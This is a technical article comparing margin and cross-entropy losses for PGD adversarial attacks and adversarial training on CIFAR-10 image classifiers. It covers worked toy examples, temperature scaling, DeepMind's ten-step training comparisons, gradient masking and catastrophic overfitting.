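The gradient at δ = 0 is correct, since a very small step to the left does raise cross-entropy. But the slope there is only 0.007, and cross-entropy rises by more than ten times that much over a full step in either direction. Between δ = 0 and δ = +1, the exponential of A's gap grows ninefold, from 0.135 to 1.221, while the Bs' combined total falls only from 0.980 to 0.711. A's share of the weight therefore rises from 12% to 63%. The gradient averages over the rivals using their shares at δ = 0, so relying on it for the whole step underestimates the effect of A, the only rival that can overtake the true class.

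The logits in this example are all linear, so the curvature that makes the cross-entropy step less effective comes entirely from the softmax. The margin step can therefore reach higher cross-entropy even when the network is linear.

The margin step raises the margin loss from −2 to 0.2. This increase of 2.2 is just over log 9, so the bound guarantees that the step also raises cross-entropy. The margin losses after the margin step and the cross-entropy step differ by only 1.98, which is less than log 9, so the bound does not guarantee that the margin step reaches the higher cross-entropy.

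### The cross-entropy step wins

The opposite case needs only three classes. Suppose A has the gap −1 + 0.5δ and a single rival B has the gap −1.2 − 2δ. A again leads at δ = 0, but this time B's gap changes faster with δ.

| δ | Gap of A | Gap of B | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.50 | 0.80 | 1.238 | wrong |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.20 | 0.512 | right |
| +1 | −0.50 | −3.20 | 0.499 | right |

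The margin step moves to δ = +1 to increase A. A gains half a unit, which is not enough to cause a misclassification, and cross-entropy ends slightly below its starting value because B has dropped sharply. The cross-entropy step gives A 55% of the weight and B 45%, for an average slope of 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 2 = −0.63, so it moves to δ = −1 and causes a misclassification.

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, object to using the margin loss to update the weights because it considers only the rival class with the highest logit, and another class's logit may be able to change faster. The objection applies equally to using the margin loss in an attack.

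The outcome in both examples depends on how high each rival's gap can get within the allowed range. For linear logits, this is the current gap plus ε times the sum of the absolute entries of its gradient. In the ten-class example, A's gap can reach 0.2 and each B's can reach −1.78. In the three-class example, A's can reach −0.5 and B's can reach 0.8. Neither loss computes these reachable gaps. The margin loss uses only the current gap, and cross-entropy combines current gaps with slopes in a way that depends on the number and spread of the rivals. An attack could compute the reachable gaps directly, but it would need a gradient for every rival, which takes nine backward passes per image with ten classes.

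### More steps and new starts

Further steps don't help in either example. At δ = −1 in the ten-class example, the slope of cross-entropy is −0.17, so the next step leaves the allowed range and the projection returns δ to −1. The margin attack in the three-class example stays at δ = +1 for the same reason. Each attack has reached a local maximum of its own loss. Switching losses at that point doesn't help either. In the ten-class example, the top rival at δ = −1 is now a B, so the margin loss also increases to the left. In the three-class example, cross-entropy at δ = +1 also increases to the right.

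Gowal and colleagues use the general fact behind this in their proof about MultiTargeted. When the logits are linear in the input, both losses are convex, so their graphs curve upwards like a valley. Gradient ascent climbs whichever side of the valley it starts on, so where it ends depends only on where it starts.

This also means the ten-class example depends heavily on starting at exactly 0. The bottom of the cross-entropy valley is at δ = 0.020, and the bottom of the margin valley, where A and the Bs tie, is at −0.040. The two attacks move in opposite directions only if they start between these points, an interval that covers 3% of the range. With a uniformly random start, as in standard PGD, the margin attack succeeds 52% of the time and the cross-entropy attack 49%.

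The three-class example is less sensitive to the starting point. Cross-entropy reaches the misclassified end from any start below 0.475, and the margin loss only from starts below −0.08, so their success rates under random starts are 74% and 46%. The numbers in both examples are invented, so they don't show that cross-entropy is usually better. But an example with a fixed starting point can make the difference between the losses look much larger than it is under random starts.

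Gowal and colleagues measured how often the starting point matters by drawing a million linear classifiers with one input number and three classes, with weights and biases uniform between −1 and 1. On inputs where some allowed perturbation could cause a misclassification, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, the rate fell to 92.39%. With more classes, PGD also did worse when fewer of them were reachable. They note that good classifiers typically have few reachable classes.

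MultiTargeted handles both worked examples because it tries each rival separately. However, its guarantee for linear models concerns misclassification, and an attack that finds the highest margin loss need not find the highest cross-entropy. Suppose there are two inputs, δ₁ and δ₂, and two rivals with gaps −1 + δ₁ − 0.1δ₂ and −1 − 0.1δ₁ + δ₂. Maximising either gap alone raises it to 0.1, which causes a misclassification with a cross-entropy of 0.801. Setting both inputs to +1 makes both gaps −0.1, so the classification is correct, but the cross-entropy is higher, at 1.033.

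### What a short schedule adds

An attack on a single input number never recovers if it starts in the wrong direction. Real images have thousands of input numbers, and progress along some of them can correct the attack's direction along others.

Suppose that two numbers δ₁ and δ₂ each range from −1 to 1, start at 0 and move by 0.25 per step, which is the same fraction of ε as a step of 2 when ε is 8. Rival A has a gap of −2 + δ₁ + 2δ₂, and eight other rivals, called B, each have a gap of −2.1 − 0.2δ₁. Both attacks increase δ₂, which raises A's gap and doesn't affect the Bs. The margin attack also increases δ₁, but the cross-entropy attack at first decreases it.

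| Steps | Cross-entropy attack: (δ₁, δ₂) | Cross-entropy reached | Margin attack: (δ₁, δ₂) | Cross-entropy reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.790 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.797 |
| 2 | (−0.50, 0.50) | 0.835 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.913 |
| 3 | (−0.25, 0.75) | 0.917 | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.140 |
| 5 | (0.25, 1.00) | 1.168 | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.509 |
| 10 | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.509 | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.509 |

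After two steps, A has gained enough on the Bs for the weighted average to change sign along δ₁, and the cross-entropy attack reverses direction along that coordinate. It reaches the corner (1, 1) on its eighth step, while the margin attack gets there on its fourth. Only the margin attack causes a misclassification within a budget of three steps, but the choice of loss makes no difference with a budget of ten.

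The turn happens because cross-entropy's direction approaches the margin direction as one rival pulls ahead. If the top rival leads every other rival by at least $D$, its share of the weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(C-2)e^{-D}}$$

For ten classes this is 25% at $D = 1$, 72% at $D = 3$ and 95% at $D = 5$. A long attack follows a mixture of rivals in its early steps and still has steps left once the mixture has narrowed to one rival, but a short attack may end before then. In a curved network the slopes of the gaps also change from point to point, so a long attack has more chances to correct its direction.

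This argument still needs to be tested by measurement. It assumes that the early mixture tends to point the wrong way, but in the three-class example the mixture was right and the single rival was wrong. A margin attack can also start towards the wrong rival and switch later if a better one overtakes it. Ding and colleagues found margin gradients unstable in practice because they jump whenever the top rival changes, so they used cross-entropy instead.

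A direct test would be to run both attacks from the same starts and record, at every step, the top rival's share of the weight and the fraction of input entries on which the two gradients have the same sign. If the argument is right, agreement should rise during a cross-entropy attack, and the margin attack's lead should shrink as the number of steps grows. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) contains part of such a record, the mean cross-entropy at each of 20 PGD steps for one ordinary and two adversarially trained networks, but only for attacks on cross-entropy. Its results also show that loss curves alone would not be enough, because the two robust networks finished only 0.052 apart in mean cross-entropy, which is a poor guide to the difference in their robustness.

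The existing evidence is indirect. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* illustrates its larger gain after single-step training with loss surfaces around a randomly chosen test image, but it varies the training method, not the number of attack steps. Ozbulak and colleagues counted steps, and their result goes the other way. They compared targeted attacks with equal-sized steps and found that cross-entropy without taking the gradient's sign needed 55 steps on average to change the prediction to the target class, while their version of Carlini and Wagner's loss needed 95.

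That result is a reason not to assume that margin losses are always faster, but it hardly tests the argument. At the start of a targeted attack, the true class holds nearly all the probability that must move to the target class. Ozbulak and colleagues prove that the cross-entropy gradient is then approximately the difference between two logit gradients, so it does not mix gradients from several rival classes.

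A network's own curvature matters more in some networks than in others. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, measured how far the features before the last layer of CIFAR-10 networks departed from a linear approximation as the input moved away from a test image. The approximation stayed good up to about the training perturbation size for adversarially trained networks, but was much worse for ordinarily trained ones. Gowal and colleagues also found that robust CIFAR-10 networks were almost linear near test images. They found that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was not, and that the number of restarts mattered more there than the loss. The linear examples are therefore a reasonable model of a CIFAR-10 network late in adversarial training, when the softmax probably supplies much of the curvature. Early in training,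 the network may add a good deal of its own.

### Temperature between the two directions

Cross-entropy and the margin loss are two points on a scale. Dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax changes the weight of rival $i$ to

$$q_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. As $T$ grows, the weights become equal and the attack follows the average of all rivals. As $T$ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the top rival, and the direction becomes that of the margin loss.

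Roth and colleagues work out the low-temperature limit for a targeted attack. The gradient with respect to the logits tends to what they call a "label flip" vector, with +1 for the target, −1 for the class that the network currently predicts and 0 elsewhere. An untargeted attack on a correctly classified image has a similar limit, with +1 for the top rival and −1 for the true class, but only after the factor $1-p_y$ has been divided out. That factor shrinks to zero as $T$ falls, and the gradient eventually underflows. The soft margin avoids the problem if it gets a temperature of its own:

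$$S_T(z,y) = T \log \sum_{i \ne y} e^{z_i/T} - z_y$$

The smoothed margin loss replaces the maximum over the wrong-class logits with a log-sum-exp at temperature $T$. Its gradient has the same direction as that of cross-entropy at temperature $T$, but without the factor that vanishes as the probability of the correct class approaches one. Its value exceeds the margin loss by at most $T \log(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes.

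In the ten-class example, the cross-entropy step turns towards the misclassified end when $T$ is below 0.66. In the three-class example, it goes in the right direction as long as $T$ stays above 0.144. Any temperature between these values, such as 0.5, solves both examples from δ = 0, though it is easy to construct other examples that need a different temperature.

Doubling all of a network's logits has the same effect as halving $T$, so the cross-entropy direction is close to the margin direction only when the logits are widely spread. This would explain why, underflow aside, the margin loss had its largest advantage on the hypersphere embedding network, whose logit gaps were below 1.

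Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, describe the same change of direction in the training gradient, with a low temperature concentrating learning on the hardest wrong class and a high one spreading it over all the wrong classes. They varied the temperature in training and kept it at 1 in the attack. A ResNet-50 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images at temperature 50 kept 93.04% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, but only 36.13% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. They present the first figure as robustness and argue that attacking at temperature 1 leaves the gradients at full strength. But an attack temperature is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the logits it divides. Defensive distillation uses the same arrangement, and the gap between the two figures suggests gradient masking.

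One remedy is to set the temperature from the logits. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) divide the logits at every step by the gap between the two highest, and they also test fixed temperatures of 5 and 20. Their targeted attacks aim to keep raising the target's logit after the network has been fooled, so that the example also fools other networks. Yu and Xu's MIFPE loss uses the same division for untargeted attacks. When the gap exceeds 1, the division raises the temperature and moves the attack away from the margin direction. In the ten-class example it sets $T = 2$, and the first step goes in the wrong direction. Yet MIFPE was a stronger attack than the margin loss on the TRADES network, so concentrating on the top rival is not always an improvement, at least when the attack has 100 steps.

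## Ten-step training at DeepMind: the margin attack adopted, then tested

Worked examples can't show which loss is better for training a real network with about ten attack steps. The most direct evidence comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Researchers there adopted the margin loss because it made their attacks converge faster, but when some of them ran a controlled comparison in 2020, it performed worse.

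### Linearity and obscurity

Uesato and colleagues used the margin loss to test defences in 2018. Following Carlini and Wagner, they argued that a loss built from logits is easier to optimise because logits respond to the input more linearly than probabilities do.

Sign steps ignore the size of the gradient and Adam's steps nearly do, so linearity must help through the direction of the step. If the logits are linear, the margin gradient is constant while the highest-scoring wrong class stays the same, whereas the cross-entropy gradient changes direction as the softmax weights on the wrong classes change.

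The same paper has a useful measure of how much an attack misses. Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack $f$ as

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

Here $L$ is the error rate under the worst allowed perturbations and $\hat L$ is the error rate under the perturbations that $f$ finds. Their difference, the obscurity, is the share of images with an adversarial example that $f$ fails to find. Nobody can compute $L$ exactly, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity.

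The DeepMind researchers did not expect adversarial training to just make adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find, but they checked with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at pairs of randomly displaced images instead of computing it directly. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

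### Ten Adam steps on the margin loss

A year later, Uesato and colleagues used the margin attack in training. They were studying whether extra images without human labels could make a network more robust, and they discuss the choice of attack only in two short paragraphs of an appendix. An ordinary classifier guessed a label for each extra image, and adversarial training then treated the guesses as true.

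For each image, the attack took ten Adam steps on the margin loss. The update loss was cross-entropy on the perturbed image plus five times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions. Both terms used the same perturbation from the margin attack to save computation.

Uesato and colleagues say that these modifications made the attack converge faster than negative cross-entropy or plain gradient updates would. They changed both the loss and the optimiser and report no run with only one of the changes, so we can't tell from their experiments how much of the speed came from the margin loss. Fast convergence is also a weak reason to choose a training attack, because an attack can settle quickly on a poor perturbation, as the margin attack does in the three-class example.

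They tested the finished networks with 20 steps of the sign attack on cross-entropy (they call this attack FGSM²⁰) and with MultiTargeted. The last column below is the difference between the two results.

| Network | Training attack | 20-step FGSM | MultiTargeted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' released network | Cross-entropy, sign steps | 47.04% | 44.54% | 2.50 |
| Uesato and colleagues' version of the same method | Margin, Adam | 52.93% | 47.10% | 5.83 |
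| TRADES, released network | KL divergence, sign steps | 57.11% | 52.58% | 4.53 |
| Unlabelled data, 34 layers | Margin, Adam | 62.18% | 53.35% | 8.83 |
| Unlabelled data, 106 layers | Margin, Adam | 63.65% | 56.30% | 7.35 |

The three networks trained with margin attacks lose the most accuracy, so the size of their improvement depends on the attack used to test them. The 34-layer network with unlabelled data beats TRADES by 5.07 points under FGSM but by 0.77 under MultiTargeted. The networks also differ in depth, data and learning-rate schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin attack. Uesato and colleagues attribute about 3 points of their advantage over Mądry and colleagues' network to a shorter schedule.

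The paper's strongest network, with 106 layers, kept 61.10% accuracy under untargeted PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts, using the same margin loss and optimiser as in training. MultiTargeted, which used 200 steps and 20 restarts for each wrong class, lowered accuracy to 56.30%. Its ninefold increase in computation doesn't explain the gap, because untargeted PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts took far more steps in total than MultiTargeted and was slightly weaker than the untargeted version with 20 restarts.

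### Checks that could not see the problem

Uesato and colleagues looked for gradient masking in this network in several ways. SPSA was no stronger than PGD overall, leaving accuracy at 64.9%, and rarely beat it on individual images. They plotted the loss around four images on which MultiTargeted had succeeded and untargeted PGD had failed, and found smooth surfaces. They also compared final losses across restarts. On randomly chosen images these losses clustered tightly, which suggested that PGD was close to the optimum. Among images that only MultiTargeted had broken, they found two on which the losses varied, and they call this evidence of masking on some images.

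The checks with SPSA and loss surfaces test less than they seem to. SPSA doesn't compute gradients, but it maximises the same margin loss as PGD, so it tends towards the same top rival. A smooth surface shows that the gradient predicts nearby values of the loss well, but not that following it uphill leads to the highest point. In the plots for the four images, a large part of the allowed set sloped away from the adversarial example and towards the point where PGD had ended. Restarts test for this problem more directly, but twenty runs can give tightly clustered results and all miss the highest point in the same way.

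Croce and Hein later tested the same network independently. Their untargeted attack maximises the margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and their targeted attack uses a similar loss for each wrong class in turn. Switching from the untargeted attack to the targeted one lowered accuracy from 62.03% to 56.27%, a fall of 5.76 points. The same switch lowered accuracy by 1.75 points for Mądry and colleagues' network, and by 1.10 points for a network by Carmon and colleagues, who had trained with TRADES and used unlabelled images from the same collection. The large gap therefore comes from this network rather than from one team's attack code, and extra unlabelled data is not enough to cause it.

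### Six pairings of attack and update loss

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks in a broad study that included a controlled comparison of losses. They varied the attack loss and the update loss but kept the network, the optimiser and the number of steps fixed. This separated the effect of the loss from that of the optimiser, which the earlier work had not done. The network was a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width multiplier of 10 (WRN-28-10, about 36 million weights), and every attack took ten sign steps of size 2 with ε = 8.

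The attack maximised cross-entropy, the KL divergence or the margin loss. The weight update used either plain adversarial training or TRADES, with the KL penalty computed at whatever perturbation the attack had found. DeepMind's researchers trained two networks for each setting. During training they saved the weights that did best on 1,024 validation images under a 40-step attack, then kept the better of the two networks.

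They measured robust accuracy twice. The weaker test was 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss. The stronger one combined the two PGD variants from AutoAttack, each with 100 steps and five restarts, with a MultiTargeted attack of 200 steps and ten restarts. These are the results with CIFAR-10 alone:

| Update | Attack loss | Clean | 40-step margin attack | AutoAttack + MultiTargeted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
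| Plain | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
| Plain | KL divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% | 2.14 |
| Plain | Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% | 1.43 |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% | 1.94 |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% | 3.19 |

And these are the results with 500,000 extra unlabelled images:

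| Update | Attack loss | Clean | 40-step margin attack | AutoAttack + MultiTargeted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Cross-entropy | 90.93% | 61.46% | 58.41% | 3.05 |
| Plain | KL divergence | 91.86% | 59.49% | 56.89% | 2.60 |
| Plain | Margin | 90.01% | 61.53% | 55.18% | 6.35 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 89.12% | 61.25% | 58.98% | 2.27 |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 88.36% | 61.11% | 59.45% | 1.66 |
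| TRADES | Margin | 86.88% | 61.37% | 57.82% | 3.55 |

Plain training with a margin attack ranks first of the six methods in both tables under the 40-step margin attack, but fifth in the first table and last in the second under the stronger test. Gowal and colleagues conclude that using the margin loss for the inner maximisation creates noticeable gradient masking, and that a TRADES update reduces it.

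Only part of the 5.93-point fall is due to the margin loss, because a stronger test lowers every network's score. The score of the network trained with cross-entropy attacks fell by 3.07 points, so the margin-trained network lost 2.86 points more. With extra data, the difference is 3.30 points.

### How firm the difference is

Gowal and colleagues trained the baseline, plain training with cross-entropy attacks, ten times in each data setting. Its robust accuracy varied by ±0.23 points with CIFAR-10 alone and ±0.25 with extra data. The margin attack's shortfall under the stronger test is much larger than this variation, at 2.01 and 3.23 points respectively. Its lead under the weaker test is 0.85 points with CIFAR-10 alone but only 0.07 with extra data, which is clearly noise.

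The spread covers only the baseline, and networks trained with margin attacks may vary more from run to run. The baseline figure also summarises ten runs, while the other rows show the better of two, which should slightly favour those rows. A test set of 10,000 images has a sampling error of about half a point when accuracy is near 50%. The error on the difference between two networks is then at most about 0.7 points, provided their failures are independent or positively correlated. The shortfalls of 2.01 and 3.23 points are well above that.

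The TRADES results are less clear. The margin attack trails the usual KL attack by 0.63 points without extra data, which could be chance, and by 1.63 with it. It trails the cross-entropy attack by 1.48 points without extra data and 1.16 with it. The margin attack does worse in all four comparisons, but each uses only the better of two runs.

The way Gowal and colleagues chose the final weights may have contributed. They used a 40-step attack on the validation set to pick both the stopping point and the better run. If that attack misses the weaknesses that margin training leaves, this method will tend to favour the weights where it misses the most. A stronger validation attack might therefore have led them to a better margin-trained network, and they recommend strong validation attacks.

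Another of their experiments varied the number of steps in the cross-entropy attack, using the plain update. Four steps gave a robust accuracy of 47.91% and eight gave 50.05%, so the 48.79% from ten margin steps lies between them. With extra data, four cross-entropy steps gave 55.49%, slightly more than the 55.18% from ten margin steps. Ten steps with the margin loss therefore made the finished network about as robust as a shorter cross-entropy attack did, although the hope was that a better attack loss would substitute for a longer attack.

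The tables also show that a mismatch between attack loss and update loss is not always harmful, since a cross-entropy attack with a TRADES update gives the best of all the results without extra data. Pairing the KL attack with the plain update gives the highest clean accuracy but low robust accuracy, which falls only slightly between the tests. This pattern suggests an attack that is too weak rather than masking. If the network already misclassifies the clean image, an attack that only moves the prediction away from its clean value may push it towards the true class.

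Masking can also arise without a margin attack. Gowal and colleagues trained one of their large networks with MART, which changes the update loss to treat misclassified images differently. The network's accuracy fell from 71.08% under 20 steps of PGD to 60.63% under the stronger test. A fall this large suggests masking but doesn't identify its cause.

### The decoy hypothesis

One possible cause is the weakness that MultiTargeted was designed to avoid. Suppose that, of two wrong classes, A has the highest score near the image but can't overtake the true class anywhere in the allowed set, while B scores slightly lower but can overtake it. An attack that climbs the margin loss from near the image will try to raise A above the true class and miss the adversarial examples for B.

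The one-dimensional example in the MultiTargeted paper has this form, and two restarts succeed on it 75% of the time. Gowal and colleagues also draw a more extreme case, in which the reachable class ranks highest in only a small part of the range and two restarts succeed 25% of the time, or about 13% per start. Twenty restarts would still succeed 94% of the time, but training normally uses a single start each time it visits an image. A decoy that a test with many restarts would get past can therefore hide a class from most of the training attacks.

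Their random linear classifiers show that such cases also arise by chance. PGD failed there only on classifiers with just one reachable class.

These examples have a single input number, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so they make random restarts look more useful than they are on images. Suppose the logits are linear and every input has the same influence on a rival's gap. The attack can push all the inputs the same way, but the changes in a random start mostly cancel. A random start therefore typically shifts the gap by $1/\sqrt{3 \times 3072}$, or 1/96, of the shift that the attack can produce. A rival that leads by more than a small amount at the clean image will still lead at nearly every random start.

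The earlier three-class example, with A's gap at −1 + 0.5δ and B's at −1.2 − 2δ, can be redone this way by making δ the average of 3,072 numbers, each between −1 and 1, instead of a single number. Random starts now put δ within a few hundredths of 0. The margin attack needs a start below −0.08 to find B, so it almost always fails, whereas before it succeeded 46% of the time. The cross-entropy attack needs a start below 0.475, so it almost always succeeds. The ten-class example changes just as much in the opposite direction, with the margin attack now nearly always succeeding and the cross-entropy attack nearly always failing. So on images the choice of loss could matter more than the one-dimensional success rates suggested, and which loss does better would depend on the rival classes.

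This fits what Gowal and colleagues saw on four CIFAR-10 networks, including the 106-layer network trained with margin attacks. Adding restarts to ordinary PGD soon stopped helping, and MultiTargeted with a single restart per class beat PGD with hundreds of restarts.

### What a decoy would do to training

In the three-class example, the margin attack trains the network on the image at δ = +1, where cross-entropy is slightly lower than at the clean image, so the adversarial example is easier than the original. In the weight update, A receives 94% of the pressure on the wrong classes and B receives 6%. The network misclassifies the image at δ = −1, where B leads by 0.8, but the update does not directly correct this error.

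Training would fail to remove weaknesses that the attack doesn't find, but it wouldn't build decoys, because the update treats the perturbation as fixed and so no part of its gradient rewards the network for misdirecting the attack. Training would also partly correct itself. If the updates lower A by more than 0.2 while B stays where it is, B takes the lead at the clean image, and the attack then finds the misclassification at δ = −1. Training would then lower B until A leads again. How much remains hidden depends on how often the lead switches between A and B during training, and simple examples can't settle that.

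A cross-entropy attack is less exposed to decoys because every rival contributes to its gradient, which is how it finds B in the example. The TRADES update might help for a related reason. Its KL penalty compares all the class probabilities with the clean prediction, so it discourages large changes in any class, including those the attack was not targeting. But this penalty, too, applies only at the perturbation the attack found.

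### Tests of the hypothesis

By definition, the margin loss and the targeted loss for class $t$ are identical wherever $t$ is the top rival. So if a targeted attack on $t$ succeeds and an untargeted margin attack with the same start, optimiser and step size fails, some other class must have been the top rival for at least one step of the untargeted attack. Uesato and colleagues describe their MultiTargeted attack as the same as their untargeted one apart from the targets. Setting aside luck with the random starts, the 4.80-point difference between them therefore comes from images on which the untargeted attack spent at least one step pushing towards a different class from the one whose targeted attack succeeded.

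It is still unclear whether margin training causes this. The gap between tuned PGD and MultiTargeted is much smaller on the networks that Gowal and colleagues took from public leaderboards. With equal numbers of gradient steps, it was 0.46 points for Mądry and colleagues' network (44.51% against 44.05%) and 0.63 for TRADES (53.70% against 53.07%). Those networks were trained against cross-entropy and KL attacks. The decoy account predicts this pattern, but the 106-layer network differs from them in too many other ways to prove that account. The 2020 comparison by Gowal and colleagues controls for those differences, but it doesn't record which rival classes the attacks followed, and its stronger test adds steps and restarts as well as targets.

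The nearest thing to a direct measurement comes from a paper on attacks, *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022), which tracked the top rival during attacks on the margin loss. It compared Auto-PGD, the PGD variant from AutoAttack, with a new method that adds a multiple of its previous search direction to each new gradient. The new method moved further between steps and changed its top rival more often. It also found more adversarial examples on 63 of 64 robust networks. On about three-quarters of the networks, one run of the new method did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD.

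This supports the idea that margin attacks fail by staying with one rival, though the effect is modest. On 17 networks for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the change in success rate with five restarts ranged from −0.21 to +1.01 points. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports a refined version that moves further still and visits more rivals. This version beat both earlier attacks on 90% of 30 networks, by roughly 0.1 to 0.9 points. Neither experiment separates the effect of moving further from the effect of visiting more rivals. An attack that moves further will meet more rivals, so the longer moves could explain the gains. Neither experiment compares networks trained with margin attacks against networks trained with cross-entropy attacks.

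### A rival explanation

A margin attack can also fail without a decoy. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits the margin loss into two terms, the top rival's logit and the negative of the true class's logit. If their gradients point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one. The paper illustrates this with two classes and a single input number between −2 and 2. At the starting point, the true class's logit falls steeply to the right, while the rival's logit rises more gently to the left. The attack goes right and fails, although an adversarial example lies to the left.

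To measure this, Ma and colleagues take the input numbers on which the two terms disagree and divide them into those where the rival's term is larger and those where the true class's term is larger. They add up the absolute entries of the margin gradient in each group, giving $r_1$ and $r_2$, and define the gradient imbalance ratio as

$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left\{ \frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1} \right\}$$

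A ratio of 1 means balance. A standard adversarially trained network had a low ratio, and several other defences had much higher ones. On those defences, 20 steps of PGD on the rival class's logit alone, ignoring the true class, beat the same attack on the full margin loss. Their own attack optimises one term of the margin loss at a time before switching to the full loss. Of the 17 defences they tested, six lost over 2 percentage points more accuracy to it than to the best single attack they had tried before.

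Imbalance could in principle explain the masking in the margin-trained networks, but two facts make this less likely. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing, which trains towards less certain labels, as a major cause of imbalance, and the six pairings did not use it. More importantly, MultiTargeted keeps both terms of the loss, so in the two-class illustration it would be the same as the margin attack and fail in the same way. Yet on the 106-layer network, changing the target was enough to break almost 5% of the test images that had resisted. Imbalance may still contribute when there are more than two classes, since each target has its own gradient and degree of imbalance.

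Comparing the two plain-update networks from the 2020 study, one trained with cross-entropy attacks and the other with margin attacks, could separate the explanations. For each image that only MultiTargeted breaks, the test would record the successful class, the rivals the untargeted attack followed, and the imbalance ratio during the attack. If the decoy account is right, the margin-trained network should have more such images, and the successful class should start close behind the leading rival. Repeating the measurements at several points during training would show whether these images accumulate. No later work seems to have done this or repeated the six pairings.

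The main opposing result is in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, which recommends the margin loss for the training attack. Its evidence is that the loss surfaces mentioned earlier are slightly flatter after training with margin attacks. Flatness is weak evidence, because the 106-layer network also had smooth surfaces around images where untargeted PGD had missed an adversarial example. The plots do not contradict the 2020 comparison, which measured accuracy under strong attacks after ten-step training.

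## Training with one or two attack steps

A better attack loss should matter most when the attack has only one or two steps, because such a short attack has little chance to correct a bad direction. But attacks this short have another problem, which appears even when the attack and the update both use cross-entropy. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with attacks of five different lengths and tested them with the MultiTargeted attack.

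| Attack steps in training | Accuracy under MultiTargeted | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 84.42% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 83.67% |
| 4 | 45.91% | 87.70% |
| 8 | 46.03% | 87.20% |
| 16 | 46.14% | 86.78% |

The results for 4, 8 and 16 steps differ by no more than the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set, although Gowal and colleagues later measured a gain of about two points between 4 and 8 steps. Going from 2 to 4 steps adds 46 points. A loss that made two attack steps as useful as four would gain all 46 points, so it matters why two steps fail.

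### Local linearity

A one-step attack trusts the gradient at its starting point to predict the loss across the whole allowed set. Qin and colleagues measure how wrong that prediction can be:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\, \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x) \,\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy and $\delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x)$ is the change that the gradient predicts. They call γ the local linearity measure, and it is zero when the loss is exactly linear. They estimated γ throughout training with a 50-step search. It was on the order of 10 when training used one or two attack steps, and on the order of 0.1 when training used four or more. For comparison, a network that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3.

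This measure also limits how much cross-entropy any other attack can gain over a single cross-entropy step. A full sign step from the clean image has the highest predicted loss of any allowed perturbation. The true loss there is at most γ below the prediction, and the true loss anywhere else is at most γ above its own prediction. So

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \;-\; \ell\big(x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x \ell(x)\big) \;\le\; 2\gamma$$

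If γ is 0.1 for an image, no margin attack of any length can reach a cross-entropy more than 0.2 above that of the single cross-entropy step. In the ten-class example, where the margin step reached a cross-entropy 0.216 higher than the cross-entropy step did, γ is 0.33. If γ is 10, the bound is too loose to be useful. A margin attack could then do far better than the cross-entropy step, but its gradient may be just as misleading.

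### Catastrophic overfitting

The usual one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a step of size ε from the clean image. This moves every intensity with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range. Training with FGSM often works for many epochs before the network loses nearly all its robustness to attacks with more steps, while still resisting FGSM. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2024) describes it as a collapse of the inner optimisation problem.

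Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, report an FGSM-trained network that correctly classified 92.89% of clean images, 96.94% of FGSM images and none of the images from a 20-step PGD attack. FGSM had made the images easier to classify, so the network was effectively no longer training on adversarial examples.

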